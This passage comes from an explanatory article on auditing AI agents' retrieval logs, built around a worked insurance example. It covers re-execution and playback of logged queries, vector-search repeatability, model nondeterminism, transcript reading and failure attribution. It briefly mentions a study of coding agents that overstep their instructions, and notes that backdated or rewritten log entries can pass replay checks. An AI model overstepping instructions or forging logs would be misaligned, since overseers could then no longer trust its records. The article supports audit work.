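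They tested the systems on invented conversations with a coding assistant and asked 512 questions. The deletion requests described the fact as a person would, without identifying the messages that contained it.

| Memory | Questions where the model received a deleted value | Answers that repeated one |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history sent every time | 46 | 4 |
| Search over past messages | 39 | 0 |
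| Mem0, an existing memory product | 18 | 17 |
| LEDGER and LEDGER+EP | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who read only the answers would have found 4 of the 46 leaks in the first row. Finding the other 42 would require a record of what the model received. LEDGER+EP also answered 94.3% of questions correctly, compared with 82.1% for the system that sent the whole history. Its lead was smaller on new conversations from the same generator, at 91.1% to 83.3%.

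The comparison favours LEDGER because the first two systems, as set up for the test, could delete a message only if the request included its identifier, so they removed nothing. The test was also small, with four to seven deletions in each of five sets of conversations, and the same group wrote both the system and the conversations. Zero leaks is a good result for the mechanism, but real users will phrase their requests less predictably.

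Besides earlier snapshots, deletion misses the cache of model responses and the run logs, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge. The deleted database name could therefore still be in a log of what the model received on day 10. This would help an auditor asking what the agent knew that day, but the user had asked the system to forget the name. Before promising erasure, an operator needs to list every place that holds a copy and, for each one, either decide to delete it or have a legal reason to keep it.

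## Rerunning a logged retrieval

An auditor who has the P-118 entry and the data from 3 March can test the entry by re-execution, which means running the recorded query again on that data and checking whether it yields the recorded result. Brown's Quipu store does much the same when it re-evaluates an old decision under the old rules.

Playback shows the saved result without running the query again, so it shows only what the software recorded. If a bug had dropped the theft row before the application wrote its log, playback would show only fire cover every time, while re-execution would return both rows and expose the error. Writers on the subject use "replay" for both, so an auditor should ask a vendor offering replay which one the product performs.

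Neither operation has the model generate the query or the answer again. Regenerating them tests how consistent the model is, and its output may differ from the log even when the log is accurate.

| Operation | What runs again | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | The query, on preserved data | The recorded query yields the recorded result |
| Playback | At most the software around the query and the model | The software does the same things when it gets the same replies |
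| Asking the model again | The model, and usually the retrieval too | The system gave the same answer twice |

### The procedure

Before the rerun, the auditor hashes the saved result and compares it with the hash in the entry. If the hashes differ, something has damaged or changed the entry. If they match, the auditor goes on to the rerun, which has five steps.

1. Restore the data version and the permissions. For P-118, this means the data up to transaction 88213 and the rule that limited the assistant to policies P-118 and P-140.
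2. Run the logged query with the logged parameters, from an account that can only read.
3. Put the new result in the same standard order and format that the logging software used before it computed the hash.
4. Compare the new hash with the logged one.
5. If they differ, compare the rows field by field and classify the difference.

The third step is easy to take too far. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, a protocol for rerunning AI agents in finance, Khatchadourian (2026) advises removing differences in representation deliberately and never discarding fields just to get a better match. For example, the order of fields in a JSON record may not matter, but a changed account number usually does. Row order doesn't matter for P-118, because the assistant asked for a set of covers. It would matter if the assistant had asked for the five latest claims and the software had passed on only the first.

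The fifth step needs the saved rows. If the insurer kept only the hash, the auditor would know that the results didn't match, but not whether a date had been reformatted or a cover was missing.

A match is good evidence that the entry is right about what the query returns, but it doesn't show that the query ran on 3 March. Anyone with access to the earlier data could run the query in April and write a backdated entry that passes all five steps. Evidence of the date has to come from elsewhere, such as the database's own log or a hash that an outside witness received at the time.

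### Classifying a difference

An exact database query can return a different result when rerun, even if nobody has tampered with the log. The kind of difference usually narrows down the cause.

| What differs | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the row order | The query set no order | Sort both results and compare again |
| Some of the rows, and the row count equals the limit | Ties, or no ordering | Run the query without the limit |
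| Extra rows that took effect after the original date | A current-time function | Replace the function with the logged date |
| Other extra or missing rows | Wrong data version, missing permission rule, or erased data | Look up when the store held each row and who could read it |
| The same values, written differently | Changed software | Rerun unrelated entries from the same period |
| Different values in the same row | Wrong row version, or a false entry | Compare with the row's history |

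Row limits cause the most confusing cases. The manual for the PostgreSQL database warns that a limit without a unique ordering returns "an unpredictable subset of the query's rows". The P-118 query has no ordering. Only two rows match and its limit is 100, so only their order can vary, but with a limit of 1 the database could have returned either fire or theft. The manual adds that this is not a bug, because SQL doesn't guarantee an order unless the query specifies one.

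Sorting a query's results does not fix the order of rows that tie. In PostgreSQL's *BUG #10164*, a user sorted a table by a column in which several rows had the same value. With a limit of four, the database returned rows 1, 7, 17 and 3. With a limit of five, it returned 1, 7, 17, 28 and 3, so row 3 was no longer among the first four. A developer can prevent this by using a unique column, such as the row identifier, as the final sort key.

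If a logged query has a limit but no rule for breaking ties, the auditor can rerun it without the limit. The log entry is consistent with the data if every logged row meets the query's conditions and any rows that changed places are tied. The rerun cannot confirm that the database originally returned those rows, so the auditor has to rely on the saved result for that.

Permission rules can have the same effect even when they hide no rows. In November 2025 the developer Tom Lane answered a user on the PostgreSQL bug list whose results changed under row-level security, the feature that enforces rules like the one for customer K-204. He explained that such a rule is one of many things that can make the database choose a different plan for running the query, and that a different plan may return the rows in a different order if the query doesn't specify one. An auditor who skips the permission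 rule because it excluded no P-118 rows could therefore get a different result if the query has a low row limit.

Errors from current-time functions are harder to notice because the data is correct. Suppose the query used `CURRENT_DATE`, and on 3 March the store already held a glass cover due to start on 8 March. An as-of query run on 10 March restores the data of 3 March, but the function returns 10 March, so the glass cover appears in the result and looks like a row that the assistant missed.

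Software changes tend to affect many entries at once. A database upgrade may alter how the system sorts accented letters, rounds decimals or writes times. If two hundred unrelated entries from March all fail the comparison in the same way, the upgrade is a much more likely explanation than two hundred false entries. Keeping an installable copy of the old version lets the auditor confirm this.

If the insurer has deleted a customer's rows at the customer's request, the rerun will return fewer rows than were logged. Without a record of the deletion, a reviewer can't tell whether the missing rows were deleted or invented.

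### Repeating a vector search

A search is repeatable if the same inputs give the same result, and explainable if a person can state why it returned one passage and not another. Lacasse and colleagues object that vector search is opaque. Their objection concerns explainability, and a search that is hard to explain can still be audited if it is repeatable.

Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, measured repeatability using FAISS, a common library for vector search, mostly with 100,000 documents and 1,000 queries from a public collection. To test the search alone, they computed and saved the vectors once, then built the index and ran the queries five times. Every type of index they tried returned the same documents in the same order in all five runs.

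Several of these indexes are approximate, and building them involves random choices. One type, for example, groups the vectors into clusters from random starting points. Wang and Tallent fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine these choices, so every build made the same choices. The results did not change when they ran the search on graphics chips or divided the collection among four computers.

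They found variation in other parts of the pipeline.

| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with saved vectors and fixed seeds | Identical results |
| 1,980 documents added to about 7,920 | About 80% of the original top 50 remained |
| A different embedding model | 43% to 54% of the top 50 in common |
| A different number format for the vectors | Slightly different vectors |

After the addition, the documents that stayed in the top 50 of the vector search kept the same relative order, and new ones pushed the others off the list. In the keyword search for "flood damage", new passages changed the order of the old ones. A vector score depends only on the query and the passage being scored, so an auditor who can run an exact search over the current collection can recover the old ranking by removing the passages added later, provided nobody has edited or deleted the earlier ones.

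The effect of number formats is small but can matter near a cut-off. Wang and Tallent measured a distance of about 0.0006 between vectors stored in 32-bit and 16-bit formats. If all vectors have length 1, a shift of that size in both the query and the passage changes a cosine score by at most about 0.001. Passage W-31/2 missed the insurer's cut-off by 0.01, so it would still have missed it. With BF16, a coarser 16-bit format, the distance was eleven times larger, enough in the worst case for W-31/2 to meet the cut-off. The log should therefore record the number format along with the embedding model.

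The result for identical inputs is strong, but it comes from one library under careful control, with five runs of each set-up. An insurer that adds passages to its index all day, perhaps from several programs at once, may not be able to rebuild the same index from the texts and a seed, so saving the built index is safer.

Repeatability is enough to settle a dispute about what the system retrieved. A customer who asks why the assistant treated one clause of the booklet as more relevant than another needs more than this, since a score contains no explanation in words. A repeatable retrieval can also be poor, since an approximate index can miss the same relevant passage every time.

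### Putting the same question to a live system

Someone outside the company cannot restore the data or the index and can only query the live system again. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) did this in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* with Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit and writes an answer from the posts it finds. They wrote 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 communities and submitted the whole set three times, about five hours apart. They then compared the listed sources and the answers for each pair of runs.

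| | Large communities | Small communities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with identical sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Questions with identical sources in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Nearly identical text when the sources matched | 89.6% | 74.8% |

When a pair of runs retrieved different sources, the two lists usually differed a lot. For large communities, the typical overlap in such pairs was 0.26, measured as the number of posts in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The text was nearly identical in only one of 8,657 such pairs. Goyal and colleagues conclude that most of the variation between runs came from retrieval and little from the model's writing.

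This need not contradict Wang and Tallent, whose laboratory test held everything fixed except the run itself. A live product may rewrite the question before searching, add new posts by the hour, or skip a server that responds too slowly. Goyal and colleagues kept the runs close together to limit the effect of new posts, but from outside they could not tell which of these steps varied. The all-or-nothing pattern would also fit a system that sometimes serves a saved answer. If so, the close match between sources and text would be weaker evidence that the model writes consistently. A retrieval log inside Reddit could settle this by showing whether the query, the data or neither had changed.

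So if a customer repeats her question to the insurer's assistant in April and gets different sources, she learns little about what it retrieved in March. Likewise, if the insurer repeats the question and gets a correct answer, that is little evidence that the original answer was correct.

### Playing back a recorded run

An auditor can read the rows in one entry without special software. Playback is more useful for rerunning the rest of the program with the recorded replies. In the P-118 case, the insurer could feed the two saved rows to the assistant's software and see whether it passed both to the model or trimmed one.

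*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system for running agents that supports rerunning logged retrievals. It writes every step to an append-only log, from which it can rebuild the agent's whole state. When the agent calls a model, the software hashes the entire request, including the instructions, the messages, the model's name and the available tools, and stores the reply under that hash. It stores the result of a tool call, such as a database query, under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. During playback, the agent's code runs again, and the software returns the stored reply to any request whose hash is in the log instead of making a new call.

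ActiveGraph has two modes for handling a new run that departs from the old one. In permissive mode, the default for loading a run, it sends any request with no matching hash live and records the reply as a new event. In strict mode, it compares the new events with the recorded ones in order and stops with an error at the first difference.

Suppose the insurer has since updated its assistant to request one more column from the cover table. In permissive mode, the changed query would have no stored reply and could run against today's database, which would return the flood row too, leaving the auditor with a mixture of March and current data. Strict mode would stop at that query. It also catches code that reads the computer's clock directly, which permissive mode allows. An auditor gathering evidence should therefore use strict mode, and permissive mode suits a developer who wants to see what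 a change would do.

Nakajima calls a strict run without errors a proof that the run is reproducible. This is true only of the agent's own code, because playback reuses the logged replies. If someone deleted only theft cover from the stored query result, the text of the next request to the model would change, its hash would not match, and strict mode would stop. If the person also rewrote the later entries to fit, the altered run would pass. Nakajima's demonstration produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and gave the same counts when he ran it again. Both runs used prepared replies, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often playback would succeed on a messy commercial system.

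A replay needs more than a request's arguments to find the right recorded reply. If an assistant looks up P-118 at 10:15 and again the next day, the two requests have the same arguments but different results. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of agents, checks both the content of a request and its position in the run before returning a recorded result. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing company agents, ignores the order of calls and matches on the arguments and the simulated state of the session. It does this because a harmless change to a prompt may make an agent read two records in the opposite order, and a fixed sequence would then return the wrong one. For an audit of one past run, checking position is better because it detects changes in order, which are worth knowing about.

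A developer can also record the traffic without changing the agent. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, which places a proxy between the agent and the network. The proxy saves every request and reply, and later answers the same requests from the saved copies while blocking all outside connections. When agrepl compares two runs, it classifies differences in message headers, such as those that delivery networks add, as meaningful or noise. All 250 playbacks, across five kinds of task, reproduced their recorded runs, and the typical step took 98.3% less time.

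One would expect perfect fidelity here because, as Taiwrash writes in *agrepl*, the tool's own page, "Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution." The result shows that the tool stores and returns messages reliably, but it is not evidence that the original replies were correct. The tool captures web traffic, so it would miss a database that the assistant reads from a local file or reaches through the database's own network protocol. In either case, the insurer would need a separate query log.

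### Asking the model again

Even if the assistant repeats "fire and theft", it may have looked up different things to get there. Khatchadourian compared 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented financial tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, handled 50 data problems three times each, it reached the same decision all three times for 84% of them but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. For a record with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first had called a tool to alert a person. A repeated answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent repeated its retrievals.

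The number of runs also affects how consistent a model looks. In Khatchadourian's example, a system gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that *k* runs all agree is 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> + 0.1<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight.

Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, warns that a model's results are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks the likeliest next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which researchers gave an open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

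A rerun can produce different text mainly because the server processes it in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1. The differences inside a model are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the text may diverge from there. Fixing the seed does not prevent this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

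Reruns can also differ because servers often reuse saved calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with requests sent one at a time, so batching could not affect the results. With reuse turned off, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten set-ups. With it on, one small model's run differed from its run without reuse in 37.4% of multi-step tasks, and in 82.5% when its parameters were stored in a compressed four-bit format. A log of the complete request doesn't include what the server had saved, so it may not be enough to reproduce the output.

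Engineers can now remove much of this variation on their own servers. When the Thinking Machines researchers switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, although a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode. The slowdown can also affect other users. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of a batch of eleven by 56%.

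*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the faster calculations and pads every batch to the same size during text generation. It processed 15% to 324% more text per second than the fixed-order method. It works best on busy servers, since on a quiet one most of the batch is padding. Its guarantee holds only if the model, hardware, software and division of work between chips stay the same. vLLM, a popular open-source server program, has a similar mode, which its manual, *Batch Invariance*, still describes as a beta version.

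These methods would help the insurer only if it had run the model this way on 3 March and had kept the model and a compatible server. It probably could not do so with a model that another company hosts. Some hosted models no longer let developers set the temperature, and Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any value they request, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A log can also record the wrong temperature. In some of Khatchadourian's runs, the software logged a temperature of zero but never sent it to the provider, and the model used the default.

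## Answering audit questions from natural-language logs

Auditors sometimes have no query to rerun. If the insurer had saved only its conversations, for example, an auditor of the P-118 answer would have to work from what the customer and the assistant wrote. Auditors can answer some questions better from a transcript than from any query record, but experiments show that readers often draw conclusions that the transcript does not support.

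### What a transcript preserves

Suppose the conversation on 3 March continued, and the customer wrote "So nothing for floods?" and the assistant replied "That's right." The query record would be the same, because the assistant didn't run a second query. Only the transcript would show that she asked about floods and that the assistant told her she had no flood cover. That reply probably led her to buy the second policy.

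A transcript also preserves ambiguity. If she had asked "Am I covered for water damage?", she might have meant a flood or a burst pipe. The query record would hold only the software's interpretation, such as `cover = 'flood'`, so an auditor would need her own words to see that the question was ambiguous.

Exact records can also leave out what the model tried to do. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a ledger that recorded each tool call the server had declined, with the reason and the fields at fault, but not the arguments the model had written. The developers had omitted the arguments to keep model-written text out of the server's audit records. For ten days of measurements, they could see that a required field was missing but not where the model had put the value instead. Less exact logs had worse problems, though. One log of requested runs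 showed 48 completed runs in a minute when none had taken place.

### A procedure for reading transcripts

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects current practice from the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluator METR and other organisations. Much of its advice also suits an audit, which might go as follows.

1. **Fix the question.** "What did the system know?" is too broad. "Did the assistant tell the customer that P-118 had no flood cover?" is narrow enough to answer. Reading a few transcripts first helps, because the useful question may not be obvious until then.
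2. **Define what counts as support.** The auditor writes down, with examples, which words would justify a yes and which would not.
3. **Allow "cannot be determined".** Without this option, readers have to guess.
4. **Ask for the passage.** Each finding comes with an exact quotation and its place in the transcript.
5. **Use two readers who work separately.** Neither sees the other's answers or knows which result the auditor expects.
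6. **Check the findings against exact records.** These include the query log, the database's own log and the preserved data, if they exist.

For P-118, the transcript alone would give these answers.

| Question | What counts as support | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer ask about floods? | Her own words | Yes |
| Did the assistant tell her that she had no flood cover? | A statement or clear agreement in its reply | Yes |
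| Did the assistant look up P-118 first? | A saved query or tool call, not a mention of one | Cannot be determined |
| Did the database hold a flood row at the time? | The data as of 3 March | Cannot be determined |

The definition of support can change a study's conclusion. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, re-scored an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and one had instructions naming the wrong city. The original scorer, a language model, had flagged every statement that conflicted with the facts. By that measure, letting the agents read each other's messages raised the error rate from 0.289 to 0.554. But many of the flagged messages only reported a teammate's mistake. When three other models counted only values that an agent stated as its own, the difference was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

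Rodrigues withdrew an earlier claim that errors had spread between the agents. The new labels also come from models, and nobody has checked them by hand yet. Still, the difference between confirming something and only mentioning it matters for an insurer too, as in the reply "You mentioned flood cover, but our records list only fire and theft," which mentions flood cover without confirming it.

Dubois and colleagues report that models reading a transcript sometimes describe things that clearly aren't in it. Quotations help because a program can check whether they are genuine. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a study of interview transcripts, required its model auditor to support every claim about a transcript with a verbatim quotation, and a program found no false quotations. *EAIR* (2026), which examines risks in groups of business agents, similarly required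 every finding from 100 outside traces, 64 of them in plain text, to carry citations that a program could trace to the evidence. Such checks catch invented passages, but someone still has to judge whether a genuine passage supports the finding.

The interview study also separated two kinds of audit. In one, the auditor knew which predictions had been wrong and looked for the reason. In the other, the auditor recorded what the transcripts contained without knowing which predictions had been wrong, so hindsight did not affect the record. Similarly, a reader who knows that P-118 did have flood cover may read a vague reply as a denial, so at least one reader should not know what the customer alleges.

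### Citations without bindings

Suppose the assistant had answered "fire [1] and theft [2]". To find out what the labels refer to, an auditor needs their bindings, the recorded links from each label to a row. Yun and colleagues tested what readers do when the bindings are missing.

They used saved runs of agents that carried out tasks at a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent was supposed to write a short explanation and list the inputs it relied on, using labels such as "in-3". A fixed rule selected one value from each run, such as the account number for a payment. Of 96 runs, 64 had a suitable value. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the evidence for each case and answered three questions:

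- Did the value appear in the user's request?
- Which earlier records contained it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite?

Let *H* be the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* the labels the agent listed, and *m*(*b*) the record that label *b* refers to. The answer to the last question is

*J* = *H* ∩ { *m*(*b*) : *b* in *B* }

or the records that both contain the value and appear in the agent's list. A reader can find *H* by searching the tool log, but *m* has to come from a table of bindings.

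In one case, an agent read a bill and then made a payment to the account number on it, citing "in-3". The tool log showed that the bill contained the number, but only the table showed that "in-3" referred to the bill. Sonnet named the bill both with and without the table. Yun and colleagues counted the answer as supported only when Sonnet had the table, because without it the answer was a correct guess.

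Answering the question about citations required the table in 28 of the 64 cases.

| Reader | Bindings | Supported answers | Correctly undecided | Unsupported claims | Unsupported but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Withheld | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Withheld | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Supplied | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The last column counts the unsupported claims that matched the full record. Luna's other two answers with bindings were wrong in other ways.

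Without bindings, Sonnet made unsupported claims in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those claims happened to be right. A test that scored only agreement with the full record would have given it 79%. That score would mislead an auditor, who cannot tell the 22 correct guesses from the four wrong ones without the missing table. In all 64 cases, Sonnet found every earlier record that contained the value, so careless reading alone does not explain the unsupported claims.

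A second reader would not have solved the problem. In 11 cases, Luna and Sonnet made the same unsupported claim and were both right, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Replacing the labels with random strings didn't reliably help either, reducing Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but leaving Sonnet's at 26.

Supplying the bindings helped much more, but each reader still gave a wrong answer about citations in 15 of the 64 cases. When the runs with random labels are included, the most common errors were naming an extra record and declining to answer when the evidence was sufficient.

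A simple deterministic program that matched text and looked up labels in the table answered all 64 cases correctly, both with and without the bindings. Without the bindings, it correctly answered that the evidence was insufficient in 28 cases. With them, it identified cited records in 24 cases and found in the other 40 that the agent had listed no sources or that none of the listed sources contained the value. An auditor should therefore use a program for questions about exact text and labels, and use readers only for questions about meaning.

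In a related test, Yun and colleagues compared the tool log alone with the tool log plus the agent's own explanation. The explanation did not help the readers find the value. Luna found the right records in 60 cases with the log alone and 55 with the explanation added, while Sonnet found them in 64 and 63. Both readers correctly declined to say which records the agent had cited when they had only the log, but they made 27 and 28 unsupported claims when given the explanation without bindings.

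The experiment covers 13 tasks at one simulated bank, with one answer from each reader in each condition, and no human investigators took part. Because Yun and colleagues removed the bindings from the logs, the results don't show how often real logs lack them. Even a supported answer shows only which record the agent cited, not whether that record influenced its action.

### Organised and unorganised records

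A log can contain the right evidence in a form that makes it hard to find. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Before Profitable* with QuantHarness, their system for turning written requests into tested trading strategies. QuantHarness saves the intermediate files and decisions from each run. The researchers asked a language model to find specific pieces of evidence in 44 run records. For each piece, the model had to return the exact location and the matching hash, and it was allowed the same number of lookups for every version of the record.

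| Version of the record | Evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files without that organisation | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The first two versions held the same files, so the gap of almost 57 points came from how easily the model could navigate them. With more lookups, it might have found more in the unorganised version. Removing the intermediate files lowered the score by another 16 points.

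This tests organisation and completeness. It doesn't compare prose with queries, because even the unorganised version contained the exact files rather than a written account of them. The researchers also designed both the record and the test, and a task that requires exact locations suits a record built around links.

The result does support a practical point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems. When a log is one long chronological text, readers have to work out where each step began, what went into it and which attempts were retries before they can start on their question. An insurer that keeps only transcripts can reduce this work by numbering the messages and marking where each attempt begins and ends.

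### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying the step or component responsible for a failed run. In the P-118 case, an auditor might blame the employee who entered the flood cover late, or the assistant for replying "That's right" without another lookup.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares full traces with outputs alone. The researchers collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Experts labelled the component responsible and the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later component should have caught a mistake and didn't, they blamed the later component. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, an older model, different parts of each trace, along with the correct answer to the task or its test results.

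| What the reader received | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 62% | 28% |
| Trace without the description of the task and system | 55% | 21% |
| Trace without the inputs to each step | 54% | 18% |
| Outputs only | 51% | 16% |

The inputs include the instructions and earlier messages that a component received before it acted. Without them, a reader can see that a component didn't use a fact but not whether it ever had that fact. This is good evidence for saving the model's full input with each answer. But both versions are mostly ordinary text, so the comparison is again about completeness, not the choice between prose and queries.

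Even with the full trace, the reader usually named the wrong step. Letting it rerun parts of the system to check its answers raised the best result only from 30.3% to 33.3%. In one of the three systems, the reader found 8% of the faulty steps in the first third of the run and 52% of those in the last third, probably because the effects of an early mistake take time to appear.

Newer models do not do much better when they read a run step by step. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5-27B found the right step in 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the test set. *DeFA* (2026) reports 22% to 27% on an older test set, but about 60% when answers within three steps of the right one also count. A model may therefore help an auditor decide where to start reading.

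The labels may be part of the problem. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) reports that three experts who marked the faulty steps in 289 runs differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. When the researchers asked models the same question several times, the answers covered many of the steps that different experts had chosen. The researchers conclude that earlier tests underestimated models by accepting only one answer.

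Their criticism is fair, but a list of plausible causes is less useful to a complaints handler who has to decide whether the assistant broke a rule. The handler would do better to ask narrower questions, such as whether the assistant ran another lookup before replying "That's right".

High scores can mislead too. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined test sets in which researchers had planted errors in agents' runs. In one set of 311 runs, the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, whatever its content, was right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8%. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

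In another set, a simple word-based classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. An insurer that tests a transcript reader only on errors its staff have planted could therefore choose the wrong reader. The test should include real complaints whose causes the insurer has established.

### The missing comparison

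No published experiment appears to have tested whether auditors answer more questions correctly from a structured query log or a natural-language log of the same retrievals. Dubois and colleagues list how best to log agents' actions for analysis as an open question. Wang and colleagues' review of agent logs compares methods for adding structure to logs on six features, such as whether a method uses rules or a language model, but not on how accurately people can then answer audit questions.

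*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) comes fairly close. It used models to look for faults in tests of AI agents and sometimes gave the models evidence from the agents' runs. Full programs written by the agents helped more on one test than short written summaries did on another. The summaries raised the share of known faults that five models together found only from 83.3% to 87.5%. But the two tests contained different tasks, so the form of the evidence may not explain the difference.

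A fair experiment would give both logs the same facts. If the query log contained the returned rows and the transcript left them out, the experiment would mostly measure the effect of the missing rows. The researchers could write each query and its result as ordinary sentences, give each version to a different group of auditors, and compare their answers with the preserved data. They should count unsupported claims separately from wrong answers, since Yun and colleagues found many claims that were unsupported but right.

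### How often readers agree

The fifth step of the procedure asks for two readers, and their agreement helps to show whether the question was clear enough. Raw percentages can exaggerate it, because two readers who almost always answer "no" will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two readers agree and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each answer, then

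κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Narrow factual questions produce the best results. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of medical assistants, two people and a model judged whether an assistant had asked a particular question about eye redness. The two people agreed on all 60 conversations, and the model agreed with them on 59. When the question was whether the assistant had conveyed three specified points, the model matched the human answer in 58 of 60 conversations. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) asked whether agents had met individual goals and let human raters answer "ambiguous". In one set of comparisons, kappa between people and a model was 0.84 to 0.92.

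Agreement is lower on broader judgements. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts and a model looked for several kinds of failure in agents' teamwork. Kappa between the model and the experts' majority view ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. The experts agreed with each other least when they had to find every invented value in a long transcript. In the failure study by Chen and colleagues, the experts' first-round agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step.

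A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may still share their mistakes. In *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model and two people labeled 17 kinds of error in 42 runs. The model agreed with the people 88.0% of the time on average, and the people agreed with each other 86.8% of the time. This suggests the model could replace one of the two people, but not that its labels are right 88% of the time.

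Kappa can also be low when readers agree on nearly everything. Suppose two readers each flag two of 100 transcripts, with no overlap. They agree on 96% of the transcripts, but the agreement expected by chance is 96.08% (0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608), so kappa is slightly below zero. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions, one model reader's kappa ranged from 0.85 on one kind of violation to −0.02 on another, partly because some violations were rare. When an auditor is looking for something rare, the useful figures are how many true cases each reader found and how many false alarms it raised.

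### Searching for rare cases

After the P-118 complaint, the insurer might search its other conversations for the same mistake. In an invented example, it has 10,000 transcripts, and in 1% of them the assistant wrongly told a customer that they had no flood cover. A model that reads the transcripts flags 90% of these cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

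| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other transcripts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged transcripts, or about 15%, are true cases. If the insurer reported all 585 as mistakes, it would overstate the problem almost sixfold. The reader is still useful for choosing which transcripts a person should check. At five minutes each, reviewing the flagged transcripts would take about 49 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000.

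A second reader with the same accuracy could check the flagged transcripts first. If its errors were independent of the first reader's, it would keep 81 true cases and about 25 false alarms, so about 77% of the remaining transcripts would be true cases. The insurer would miss 19 cases instead of 10. But two models often misread the same sentence in the same way. If the second reader repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 248 false alarms would remain, and only about a quarter of the remaining transcripts would be true cases.

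Dubois and colleagues also recommend sampling the transcripts that a reader did not flag, but a small sample provides little evidence when missed cases are this rare. If the insurer randomly sampled 300 of the 9,415, it would have about a 72% chance of finding none of the ten missed cases. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1%, which could still mean more than 90 missed cases.

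Exact records can narrow the search. The mistake is possible only if the customer had flood cover on the day of the conversation, and the insurer can check this in its dated policy records. Suppose this leaves 1,000 transcripts, including all 100 true cases. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the reader would flag the same 90 true cases but only 45 others, so two-thirds of the flagged transcripts would be true cases.

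## Checking that the query matched the question

A structured query log can be complete, unaltered and easy to rerun, and still record a search for the wrong thing. The model interprets the question when it turns it into a query, before the software logs that query, so the log entry can be exact even if the model misunderstood the question.

Suppose P-118 gains a fourth cover, row C-4, on 1 April. It is named "escape of water", the term British home insurers use for leaks from pipes and appliances. On 20 April the customer's washing machine leaks through her kitchen floor, and she asks the assistant, "Am I covered for water damage?" The model writes this query, shown with its values filled in.

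```
SELECT row_id, cover, effective_from
FROM policy_cover
WHERE policy_id = 'P-118'
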